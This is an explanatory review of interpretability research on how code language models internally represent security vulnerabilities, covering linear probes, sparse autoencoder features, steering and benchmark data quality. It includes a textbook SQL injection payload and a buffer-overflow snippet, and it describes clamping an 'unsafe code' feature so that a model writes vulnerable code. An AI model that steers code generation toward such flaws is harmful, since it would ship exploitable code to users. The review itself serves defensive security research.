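# How code language models represent security vulnerabilities, and who can use that knowledge

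## Security flaws in code, and how a model's internal states are read

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can exploit to make it do what its owner did not intend. Large language models can write code that contains such flaws, and can also find them in code that people wrote. In the last few years, mostly in 2025 and 2026, researchers have looked inside these models for signals that differ between vulnerable code and its repaired version. Their methods come from interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes between input and output.

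A reliable signal of this sort could help a tool flag a flaw while a developer is still typing, or help steer a model away from writing it. It could also help attackers find flaws. Knowledge or tools that serve both protection and attack are called dual-use. Nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because companies that sell access to a model usually return only text. Most of these models have between 2 and 33 billion parameters, which is small compared with the strongest commercial systems.

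### One flaw and its repair

Suppose a website keeps its users in a database and looks them up by name with this Python function:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

SQL is the language in which programs query a database. The function pastes whatever the visitor typed straight into the query. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early, and the database receives the condition `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row. The function then returns every e-mail address in the table. This is SQL injection, and the usual repair changes two lines:

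```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    cursor.execute(query, (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Now the text of the query never changes. The program sends the name separately, as a value, so nothing a visitor types can change the query's structure.

Two public catalogues list such flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) and writing past the end of a block of memory (CWE-787). Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products and gives each a number. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes these entries with descriptions. It added 40,009 of them in 2024, 38% more than the year before, according to *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The type in an entry is sometimes wrong. CVE-2019-11922, a flaw in the compression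 library zstd, is classified as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of parallel operations. In *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an AI agent rebuilt the old version and ran it, which showed that the cause was a missing check on the size of a buffer.

The two versions of `find_user` make a vulnerable-fixed pair. Within a pair, the project, the purpose and most of the text stay the same. If a researcher instead compares a vulnerable function with an unrelated safe one, almost everything differs, and a classifier can do well by learning that image parsers tend to have flaws and date formatters don't. Pairs are easy to collect from public repositories because a repair usually arrives as a commit, a recorded change to the code. Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021), in *CVEfixes*, traced CVE entries to 5,495 such commits in 1,754 open-source projects. However, the fixed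 version is always the edited one, so a signal learned from pairs may partly reflect what edited code looks like in general. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, raise this concern about their own results and note that comparable pairs from ordinary clean-up edits in C hardly exist.

### What a model computes when it processes code

Before the model processes `find_user`, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) examines Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers each.

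A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes something from the vector and adds the result. With some rescaling steps left out:

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads (8 per layer in Gemma 2 2B). For a given token, each head computes how much weight to give every token so far, then brings over a weighted mix of their information. For example, a head could bring to the token `execute` the fact that a variable went into the query string one line earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part is a block of neurons that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. All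 the numbers computed between the input and these probabilities are activations.

In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations for the two versions of `find_user` are therefore identical up to the point in the query string where the code first differs, and only activations from that point on can distinguish the vulnerable version from the fixed one. A function of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors at every layer, but most methods require a single vector. Some researchers use the last token's vector and others average over all tokens, and this choice can affect the results considerably.

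### Reading a signal out

The simplest instrument is the linear probe. A researcher collects an activation vector $h$ for each of many functions with known labels and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{vulnerable}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out high for vulnerable code and low for fixed code. Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the model itself stays unchanged. The probe then gets functions it has not seen. The reason for keeping it linear is that a more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself from scattered hints, and its success would then tell us about the classifier. Melo and colleagues argue for linear probes on these grounds.

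An even simpler method fits nothing at all. It averages the activations of the vulnerable versions, averages those of the fixed versions, and takes the difference:

$$\hat d = \frac{\bar v - \bar s}{\lVert \bar v - \bar s \rVert}$$

where $\bar v$ is the vulnerable average, $\bar s$ the average for the fixed (secure) code, and the division sets the length to 1. The result is the vulnerability direction; its reverse, $-\hat d$, is the security direction. The product $h \cdot \hat d$ then gives any piece of code a score, namely how far its activation lies along that direction.

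Both methods start from labels, so they can only find what the researcher went looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without them. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very long list, often tens of thousands of entries. An encoder computes how strongly each part is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

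$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right term penalizes activity, which drives most of the $f_i$ to exactly zero and makes $f$ "sparse"; some versions instead keep only the few largest entries. Each entry of $f$ is an SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Ideally, one feature is strongly active on the vulnerable `find_user` and inactive on the fixed one. Training doesn't specify what a feature should represent, so a researcher looks at the texts on which it is strongest, guesses what it represents, and names it accordingly.

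### Changing the computation

If a probe separates the two versions of `find_user` perfectly, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, but the model may not use it to produce the next token. A vector of 2,304 numbers can hold a lot of information that no later layer uses, and a probe can still detect it. Likewise, finding the vulnerability direction or an SAE feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the computation and observing the effect on the output.

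Steering adds a chosen vector $u$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

A researcher might choose the security direction or the decoder column of an SAE feature as $u$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the model then produces the `?` version more often when asked to complete `find_user`, pushing along $u$ affects the code it writes. It is less clear whether the model relies on $u$ without the push, because a strong push can move the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. Too large an $\alpha$ also makes the text incoherent.

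Ablation disables part of a model to test whether a task depends on it. Al Atiiq and colleagues do this at three scales. They replace a whole layer's activations with their average over the data set, set selected neurons to zero, or switch off single attention heads. If the model can then no longer tell vulnerable code from safe code, either the disabled component was necessary for that task or disabling it damaged the model so broadly that it can do very little. It is hard to know which without a comparison, such as ablating a different component of the same size or testing the model on a task unrelated to security.

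Activation patching is gentler because the numbers it inserts come from a real run. The researcher asks the model whether each version of `find_user` is vulnerable and records $m$, the margin by which "yes" beats "no". Next comes a third run, on the vulnerable version, with one component's activation copied in from the run on the fixed version. The effect is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{vulnerable}}}{m_{\text{fixed}} - m_{\text{vulnerable}}}$$

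A value near 0 means that swapping the component makes no difference here, and a value near 1 means that swapping it alone fully changes the answer to the one for the other version. In real repairs, the two versions rarely have the same number of tokens, so their positions don't line up. Researchers can make the swap only at the final token, or construct pairs of equal length.

### Scoring with and without a partner

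Much of the disagreement about how well these signals work comes down to two ways of scoring them. Take four pairs and some invented scores, where a higher score should mean more vulnerable:

| Pair | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

The pair-ranking rate is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores higher than the fixed version. This is true of pairs A, B and C, so the rate is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

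AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, whichever pair each comes from. Four vulnerable and four fixed functions give 16 comparisons. The vulnerable score of 9 is higher than all four fixed scores, the 7 is higher than three, the 4 is higher than two and the 1 is higher than none, so AUROC is 9 out of 16, or 0.56. Guessing gives 0.5. If the two scores in pair D were swapped, the pair-ranking rate would be 100%, but AUROC would be only 0.625.

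The gap arises because a function's score depends far more on which function it is than on whether it has been repaired. A tool that receives a single function has no other version to compare it with, so it needs a fixed cut-off. No cut-off in the table labels more than five of the eight functions correctly.

### The data, and how they mislead

Five collections of code turn up repeatedly in the experiments:

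- SVEN holds 803 vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, with fixes, across nine CWE types. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, gave the same name to their method of training a model towards secure or insecure code.
- DeltaSecommits consists of real repairs from public vulnerability databases; Melo and colleagues use its 1,618 pairs in C.
- PreciseBugs comes from He, Chen and Le Goues (2023), in *PreciseBugCollector*, who gathered 12,602 real bugs and generated about a million artificial ones.
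- PatchEval covers 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in Go, JavaScript and Python, and Wei and colleagues separated the security edits from unrelated changes by hand.
- SecCodePLT, spelled differently in its own paper, *SeCodePLT* (2024), is a set of coding tasks; in its Python part, as *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, each task has one test for whether the code works and another for whether it is secure.

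Melo and colleagues call the pairs in the SVEN dataset synthetic, but Ding, Fu and colleagues write in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) that its makers labelled real functions by hand. Ding and colleagues checked a sample of 50 and found 94% of the "vulnerable" labels correct.

An easy way to build a large collection of vulnerable code is to find a commit that repairs a publicly listed vulnerability (a CVE) and mark every function it changed as vulnerable. The commit that repaired a flaw in the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ code, marks all four as vulnerable. Only one of them had the defect. In the other three, the programmer had added a line of debugging output.

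Zhang and Chen have since measured how common this is by running the code. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 5, received each function along with its repair, rebuilt the unrepaired program and tried to trigger the flaw. It confirmed 40.5% of BigVul's vulnerable labels, overturned 43.4% and left the rest undecided. They judged 581 of the agent's cases without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with at least 90% of the verdicts in every group they sampled. A confirmed label means only that the function has a real defect, which may not be the one in the CVE entry or one that an attacker can reach.

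When the same function appears in both the training and test sets, a detector can classify it correctly from memory. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set, as did 18.9% of those in CVEfixes. Random splitting can leak other information too. A commit may repair the same mistake in several functions that end up on both sides of the split, or the detector may be trained on later code and tested on earlier code. If a vulnerable function and its fixed version are separated, a probe trained on the fixed `find_user` is tested on a near-copy with the opposite label. Melo and colleagues keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split. In their experiments, the choice of splitting method changed AUROC by 0.055 when they used the last token and by 0.016 when they averaged over tokens.

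Length is an easy cue too. The vulnerable versions in DeltaSecommits are on average 20% longer than the fixed ones, so a probe that only estimated length would beat guessing. To guard against this, Melo and colleagues predict each activation from the number of tokens, subtract the prediction and look for the vulnerability direction in what remains. Detectors can score well using simple cues like this. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring word order, and it came close to the leading detectors of the time.

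Risse and colleagues also raise a more basic problem that better labels would not fix. For over 90% of the functions they examined in popular data sets, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. For example, the first version of `find_user` is harmless if its callers only pass names from a fixed list. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise describes repairs that look trivial inside the function, where only the surrounding code shows what was wrong. This problem most affects detectors that judge a function by itself. Ranking two versions of the same function is less demanding, but the ranking can't show whether the worse version was ever exploitable.

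Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to address most of these faults. They merged several older collections, removed copies that differed only in spacing, and labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function the repair changed or if the NVD description pointed to it. They put the oldest 80% of the commits in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set. Zhang and Chen's agent later confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels.

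PrimeVul is best known for its result on StarCoder2, an open-weight code model with 7 billion parameters. Trained and tested on BigVul, StarCoder2 reached an F1 score of 68.26%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flaws that raise an alarm, and is high only if both are.) The same detector scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. The drop is a slightly unfair measure of how much earlier work deceived itself, though people often quote it as one. The detector had trained on BigVul's bad labels, and PrimeVul has only about one vulnerable function for every 32 benign ones, which by itself pulls F1 down. But even when trained on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 reached only 18.05%. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, labelled both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs.

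Those figures are from 2024. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) trained a probe on the activations of three newer open-weight models and reached 60.0% accuracy on PrimeVul's paired test functions with the best of them, GLM-5.3-Flash. Asked directly with the same prompt, the models gave answers that were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate than the probe. The probe labelled both functions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and swapped the labels in 2.3%, while random guessing would do each in 25% of pairs. In the other three quarters of pairs, the probe gave both functions the same label. When it gave them different labels, it was correct about nine times in ten.

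Lbath and Amini also checked for leakage. In cross-validation on the development data, keeping each project entirely on one side of the split lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.7 points, which suggests that the probe does not rely on familiarity with particular projects. In the final test, accuracy on the newest code was about 6 points lower than in cross-validation. They have not yet tested the probe on flaws that became public after the models' training ended, and PrimeVul's fixes had been in open repositories for years by then.

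## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to insecure code

The search for SAE features that respond to insecure code began with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The smallest had about one million features and the largest about 34 million. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

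### Three features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Three of the features concern faults in code:

| Feature | Text that activates it | Images that activate it | Output when turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Code with security vulnerabilities, and discussion of such vulnerabilities | People bypassing security measures | C code with a buffer overflow |
| Code error | Bugs and exceptions in several programming languages | None reported | An error message for code that has no error |
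| Backdoor | Discussion of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) | Hidden cameras and microphones, advertisements for keystroke loggers, jewellery with a concealed USB drive | Code that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it |

A million features are too many to inspect by hand, so Templeton and colleagues used a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples to find the unsafe-code feature. They fitted a linear classifier to the feature activations on these samples and looked for features that separated the two groups. They needed labels to find the feature, even though the SAE had learned its features without them.

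They then tested its effect by clamping it, which means holding it at a chosen value $c$ on every token. Clamping feature $i$ changes the activation to

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's decoder column. This is steering along $w_i$, with the strength adjusted at each token. With the unsafe-code feature at five times the highest value seen in the SAE's training data, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote C code that never released the memory it had reserved and that contained an overflow of this form:

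```c
char *copy = malloc(strlen(name));
strcpy(copy, name);
```

`strlen` doesn't count the zero byte that marks the end of a string, but `strcpy` copies it, so the program writes one byte past the memory it reserved. Without the clamp, the model made neither mistake. This is a single published example, with no figure for how often the clamp produces a flaw.

Templeton and colleagues found that the code-error feature is active on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt") in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It is also active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. When they clamped the feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. In one case the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the prompt.

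### Why an abstract feature makes a poor detector

The unsafe-code feature was active on vulnerable C code, English text about vulnerabilities, and images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. These inputs have few or no tokens in common, so the simplest explanation is that the feature represents something else they share, such as security being broken. A separate feature is active on the word "vulnerability", which makes it less likely that the unsafe-code feature only tracks security vocabulary.

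This breadth is a problem for a detector. Suppose the developer who repairs `find_user` adds the comment "use a parameter here to prevent SQL injection". A feature that responds to both vulnerable code and mentions of vulnerabilities could then be more active on the repaired version than on the original, which contains the vulnerability but doesn't mention it. Security tests, documentation and warnings in comments could cause false alarms in the same way. Templeton and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, since they were not building a detector, and they state that their work does not show any feature to be useful for safety.

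A classifier that combines many features could avoid this problem by learning to discount the ones that respond to talk about security. The later studies of detection take this approach.

### Bugs in Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used existing SAEs for two small open-weight models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They ran buggy functions and their repaired versions through each model and ranked the SAE features by how much each one changed between the two versions:

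$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| f_j(\text{buggy}_i) - f_j(\text{fixed}_i) \right|$$

The ranking uses the absolute value of each feature's change, so a feature that changes a lot ranks high even if it goes up in half of the repairs and down in the other half. The highest-ranked features were the inputs to a random forest, a classifier that takes the majority vote of many decision trees.

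The best F1 scores on the three data sets were as follows:

| Data set | Bugs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 from recent repositories | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 from open-source projects | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval | 162 inserted artificially | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

These scores are higher than those of simple classifiers trained on word statistics and of three small language models (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) that the researchers fine-tuned on the same task. But the scores are less impressive than they look. The GitBug-Java test set had only about 36 snippets (a fifth of the 180 taken from its 90 bugs), so one more mistake would lower accuracy by almost three points. Half of the HumanEval snippets are buggy, so a program that called every snippet buggy would also get an F1 of 0.67.

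Most of the bugs in these collections are also not security flaws. In one example from the paper, the buggy function ends a database address with a slash even when there is no database name to add. A GPT-2 Small feature is more active around the lines that build the address. That may help a developer find the mistake, but it isn't evidence that the feature is related to security.

Melo and colleagues did not train a classifier on the raw activations in this study, so we can't tell from the scores whether the SAE helped. The SAE computes its features from those activations and cannot add information to them, so the same classifier might have done as well without it.

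### SAGE, an autoencoder trained with labels

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, made that comparison. They worked with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and left the models themselves unchanged. For each layer they trained an SAE on the last token's activation, with 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct whatever is most prominent in the activation, and a faint trace of a vulnerability may be lost. SAGE therefore adds a third term to the training loss:

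$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \gamma\, C(f, y)$$

$S(f)$ approximates the share of features that are active, and $C(f, y)$ is the error of a linear classifier that predicts the label $y$ (vulnerable or safe) from the features. The labels thus shape the features themselves. Shan and colleagues also trained a version without the third term, and a linear probe on the raw activations. With CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta, the results were:

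| Method | BigVul: flaws found | BigVul: alarms correct | PrimeVul: flaws found | PrimeVul: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77% | 25% | 70% | 6% |
| SAE without labels | 55% | 75% | 29% | 14% |
| SAGE | 78% | 82% | 32% | 18% |

On BigVul, SAGE finds as many flaws as the probe and raises far fewer false alarms. A different cut-off could not produce that result, so the SAE clearly adds something. But Zhang and Chen's agent overturned 43.4% of BigVul's vulnerable labels. If that share holds in the cleaned copy that Shan and colleagues used, a detector that flagged only real defects could find at most about 57% of the functions labelled vulnerable. SAGE found 78%, so part of its success would then have to come from recognising functions that BigVul labels vulnerable for other reasons, such as being the kind that programmers tend to change while repairing something else.

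The advantage is smaller on PrimeVul, which has much better labels. Going by the percentages, the probe found 383 of 549 flaws and raised about 5,900 false alarms, while SAGE found 178 and raised about 820. Which is better depends on whether someone has time to check the probe's false alarms. Shan and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guessing. SAGE scores higher on it, at 0.24 against 0.15 for the probe, although the published alarm rates work out to 0.22 for SAGE. The probe scores higher on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flaws found and the share of safe functions passed, at 72.7% against 64.5%. Both measures depend on where each method puts its cut-off. The probe was trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, and a stricter cut-off would have reduced its false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on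 a cut-off, but Shan and colleagues do not report it.

The third data set, PreciseBugs, was the hardest. Its test samples date from after January 2023 and cover 13 languages, and about 21% of them are buggy. Between 23% and 25% of SAGE's alarms were correct, depending on the model, so a flagged sample was only slightly more likely to be buggy than one picked at random. When a file was too long to process, Shan and colleagues cut out a window centred on the known location of the bug or its repair, information that would not be available in ordinary use.

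Shan and colleagues attribute the gains to "signal submersion". In the deeper layers, the difference between the average vulnerable and the average safe activation has less than 5% of the length of the overall average activation, and they argue that the rest of the code's meaning obscures it. This ratio alone should not make a linear probe less accurate, because the overall average is the same for every function and the probe's constant $b$ cancels it. Scatter between functions can make it less accurate. They measured that too, and found that the two groups are easiest to separate in the middle layers and harder to separate towards the end. On PreciseBugs, SAGE's features separated the groups 12.7 times as well as the best layer of the original model. However, SAGE's training rewards this kind of separation, and most of the alarms on the same data set were still wrong.

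A simpler possible explanation for the SAE's advantage is that it is nonlinear. It sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a linear classifier on top of it can respond to combinations that a plain probe misses. When trained with labels, SAGE is close to an ordinary neural network with one very wide hidden layer. The version trained without labels also beat the probe on BigVul, which is some evidence that sparse features themselves help. Settling the question would require a comparison with a network of the same width, trained on the same activations without the reconstruction and sparsity terms, which Shan and colleagues did not include.

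### Features for correct and incorrect programs

A detector can use features that the model itself does not use. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict whether a program will work and features that can change whether it works. They studied ordinary correctness, which is easier to measure than security. Gemma 2 2B attempted 1,000 short Python problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They read the SAE features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the features could only reflect the task and how likely the model was to solve it.

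For prediction, Tahimic and Cheng chose the features whose average strength differed most between problems the model went on to solve and problems it failed. The best error-predicting feature reached an F1 of 0.821, which they call reliable enough for an alarm. But the model fails about 70% of the problems, so an alarm that always went off would do almost as well, with an F1 of 0.82. The feature flagged 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC was about 0.6, which is a weak signal. They also report that F1 rose to 0.986 when the model chose its tokens more randomly. This is probably because more programs failed, which makes a constant alarm correct more often.

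For steering, the researchers chose features that were active on one group of problems and rarely on the other. Steering with the best "correct" feature repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. If the model solves about 300 of 1,000 problems, that means about 28 repairs and 44 new failures. In one genuine repair, the model replaced a letter-counting function that set every count to zero with a working loop. Steering with the best "incorrect" feature made the model repeat the digit 8.

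Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error-predicting feature predicts an error. That would change little with this feature, because it predicts an error for about 98% of all problems.

They also removed the "correct" direction from the model's weights. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had worked, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature's direction. So the model depends on the "correct" direction, but without it the model mostly wrote comments or nothing at all. The tokens that the feature most promotes are spaces, tabs and comment marks, so it may represent something closer to "start writing code here" than "this code is correct". In experiments that steer towards secure code, it is also hard to tell a specific effect from a general one.

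### How far to trust a feature's label

A feature's label is based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20. A feature may also be weakly active on thousands of other texts, which may have little to do with the label. The features they checked became less specific as activation weakened. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A detector has to work on ordinary code, where a flaw may be a minor detail that activates the feature only weakly.

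Melo and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about their own Java results. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The features from these SAEs scored about as well on an automated interpretability test as features from trained models. Some features that look meaningful may therefore reflect patterns in the input text, such as which words occur together, rather than anything the model has learned.

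One way to check a feature's label is to sample activations at every strength instead of only the strongest. Templeton and colleagues did this for four features, with a larger Claude model judging about 1,000 samples for each, and strong activations nearly always matched the label. However, they picked those four because their meaning was simple, and the unsafe-code feature was not among them. Another way is to write test cases that could prove the label wrong, as they did with misspellings in code and in prose. For the unsafe-code feature, the obvious tests would be pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, and safe code with comments about security.

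The third reply is steering. The unsafe-code feature was named from the texts that activated it, and turning it up then made the model write unsafe code, which would be unlikely if the label were wrong. This is good evidence that the feature is related to insecure code, but weaker evidence about normal operation, because the clamp held the feature at five times its highest observed value. Steering also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities fail to activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues say they found such misses hard to measure for any feature, partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its label.

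SAEs can also lack features for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that are rare in the training data were the most likely to be missing, so unusual types of vulnerability could well be missing too.

Finding a direction from labelled examples avoids the naming problem, since the researcher decides beforehand what it should separate. Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with labelled directions on seven concepts, building each direction from only one or two examples of each kind. The SAE feature steered the model usefully in all seven cases, including code errors, while the labelled direction did so in two. The team expects the gap to shrink or disappear with more examples, and researchers can now build such directions from thousands of pairs of vulnerable and fixed code.

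### Larger models

Shan and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger versions of two model families, up to CodeLlama-34B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. SAGE still outperformed ordinary further training, which improved little with size. This suggests that usable features exist at this scale, but labels helped to create them. In the smaller models, about 220 such features together account for 95% of the detector's best performance, and Shan and colleagues do not single out one that responds to insecure code as the Claude feature does.

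They also tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, but only by asking them whether code was vulnerable. On PrimeVul, Claude Opus 4.5 found 85% of the flaws, but only 5% of its alarms were correct. Such answers do not reveal what features a model has. None of these studies examines the activations of a commercial model newer than Claude 3 Sonnet, so they do not show whether today's strongest models have a comparable unsafe-code feature. Researchers outside the companies cannot check this without access to the activations.

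## A direction that ranks vulnerable code above its fix in eight models

With enough labelled pairs, a researcher can skip the autoencoder and compute a vulnerability direction directly from the activations. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo and colleagues do this for C code in eight open-weight models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The models are two sizes each of CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5, plus DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the analysis uses the C part of DeltaSecommits, but they also test whether the direction ranks vulnerable code above its fix on 423 pairs from SVEN and 4,101 from PreciseBugs.

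### Three readings of the same activations

| Question | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two CWE types does a vulnerable sample have? | Linear probe | Median AUROC 0.877 |
| Is a single sample vulnerable or fixed? | Linear probe | Peak AUROC 0.648 |
| Which version in a pair is the vulnerable one? | Vulnerability direction | 87–88% of pairs correct |

The probes for CWE types use only vulnerable samples. They separate most unlike types easily but are less accurate on related memory flaws, with AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72. A high score doesn't require any knowledge of security, because SQL injection occurs in code that builds database queries and buffer overflows in code that copies bytes. The repaired versions build the same queries and copy the same bytes. Melo and colleagues therefore treat this as a test of whether the model represents what the code does.

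A tool that scans single functions depends on the second result, which is weak at 0.648. Averaging the activations over all tokens accounts for 0.117 of that figure, so a probe on the last token alone would do little better than guessing. Melo and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with 64 hidden units, and it scored 0.635 to 0.644.

The direction is computed from training pairs and tested on held-out pairs. The rate of 87 to 88% slightly overstates the result, since the average over all eight models is about 85%. Model size makes little difference in this range. The 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 average 85.9%, and the larger versions average 85.6%.

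### Stability across layers and types of flaw

In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction barely changes between layer 3 and layer 23. Directions from different layers in this range have cosine similarities of 0.988 to 0.996, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and the ranking rate is also nearly constant. At layer 27, the last layer, the similarity to earlier layers drops to about 0 and the ranking rate drops to 70%.

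A single early computation could explain this stability, because each layer adds to the residual stream and whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The signal is already at full strength at layer 3, when the model has had few steps in which to connect a write to a buffer with the check that should come before it, so it probably reflects something fairly simple about the text. The performance of the probe for single samples does change with depth. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, its AUROC rises from 0.60 at layer 3 to 0.66 at layer 19 and then falls.

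Melo and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of four families of flaw (memory safety, injection, resource management and information disclosure) and tested it on the other families. A direction from buffer overflows ranks 83.9% of the information-disclosure pairs and 80.0% of the resource-leak pairs correctly. They report a mean of 83.9% over all combinations, but only 70 to 75% for injection. The true mean is probably a little lower, because with injection that low, the remaining combinations would have to average more than 83.9%, the highest value they report.

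Even so, the directions clearly carry over between types of flaw. One explanation is that the models represent something general, such as whether code uses input without enough safeguards. Another is that repairs of different flaws change the code in similar ways. The weaker result for injection fits the second explanation rather well, because repairs of memory flaws often add a check, while the repair of `find_user` replaced one way of building a query with another and added almost nothing. But injection could also be a different kind of problem from the other three.

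### How ranking can succeed where classification fails

Suppose the scores of fixed samples follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The scores of vulnerable samples follow a curve of the same width with a somewhat higher average. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the averages and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

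where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUROC of 0.648 requires a gap of about 0.54 standard deviations, which puts the vulnerable average at 55.4. The curves overlap so much that even the best cut-off, at 52.7, labels only 61% of samples correctly.

Ranking a pair depends only on the difference between its two scores. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of the two versions. Then

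$$\text{pair-ranking rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

If the two scores in a pair were uncorrelated, $\rho$ would be 0 and the vulnerable version would score above its fix about 65% of the time, which is the AUROC. A rate of 87% requires a correlation of about 0.89, which is plausible for two texts that are mostly identical. At that correlation, the vulnerable version scores 5.4 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the difference is rarely negative.

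This is only an illustration, because the two published figures come from different readouts. The 87% comes from an average difference in the raw activations, and the 0.648 comes from a fitted probe on activations that Melo and colleagues first standardised and reduced to 50 components. Those components keep 61% of the variance, so the reduction could lose part of a difference that is small relative to the variation between functions. However, doubling the number of components changed AUROC by less than 0.01.

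The same bell curves also roughly match a result from other models and data. With the cut-off at 52.7, they imply that a detector would label both versions correctly in about 22% of pairs, swap the labels in about 1% and give both versions the same label in the rest. Lbath and Amini's probe on PrimeVul labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and swapped the labels in 2.3%.

Melo and colleagues describe the signal as relational, meaning that the model encodes "version A is riskier than version B" better than "version A is vulnerable", but their results don't require this. The model processes each version separately, and the researcher compares them afterwards by subtraction. An ordinary score that varies a lot between functions and shifts a little with each repair would produce both numbers.

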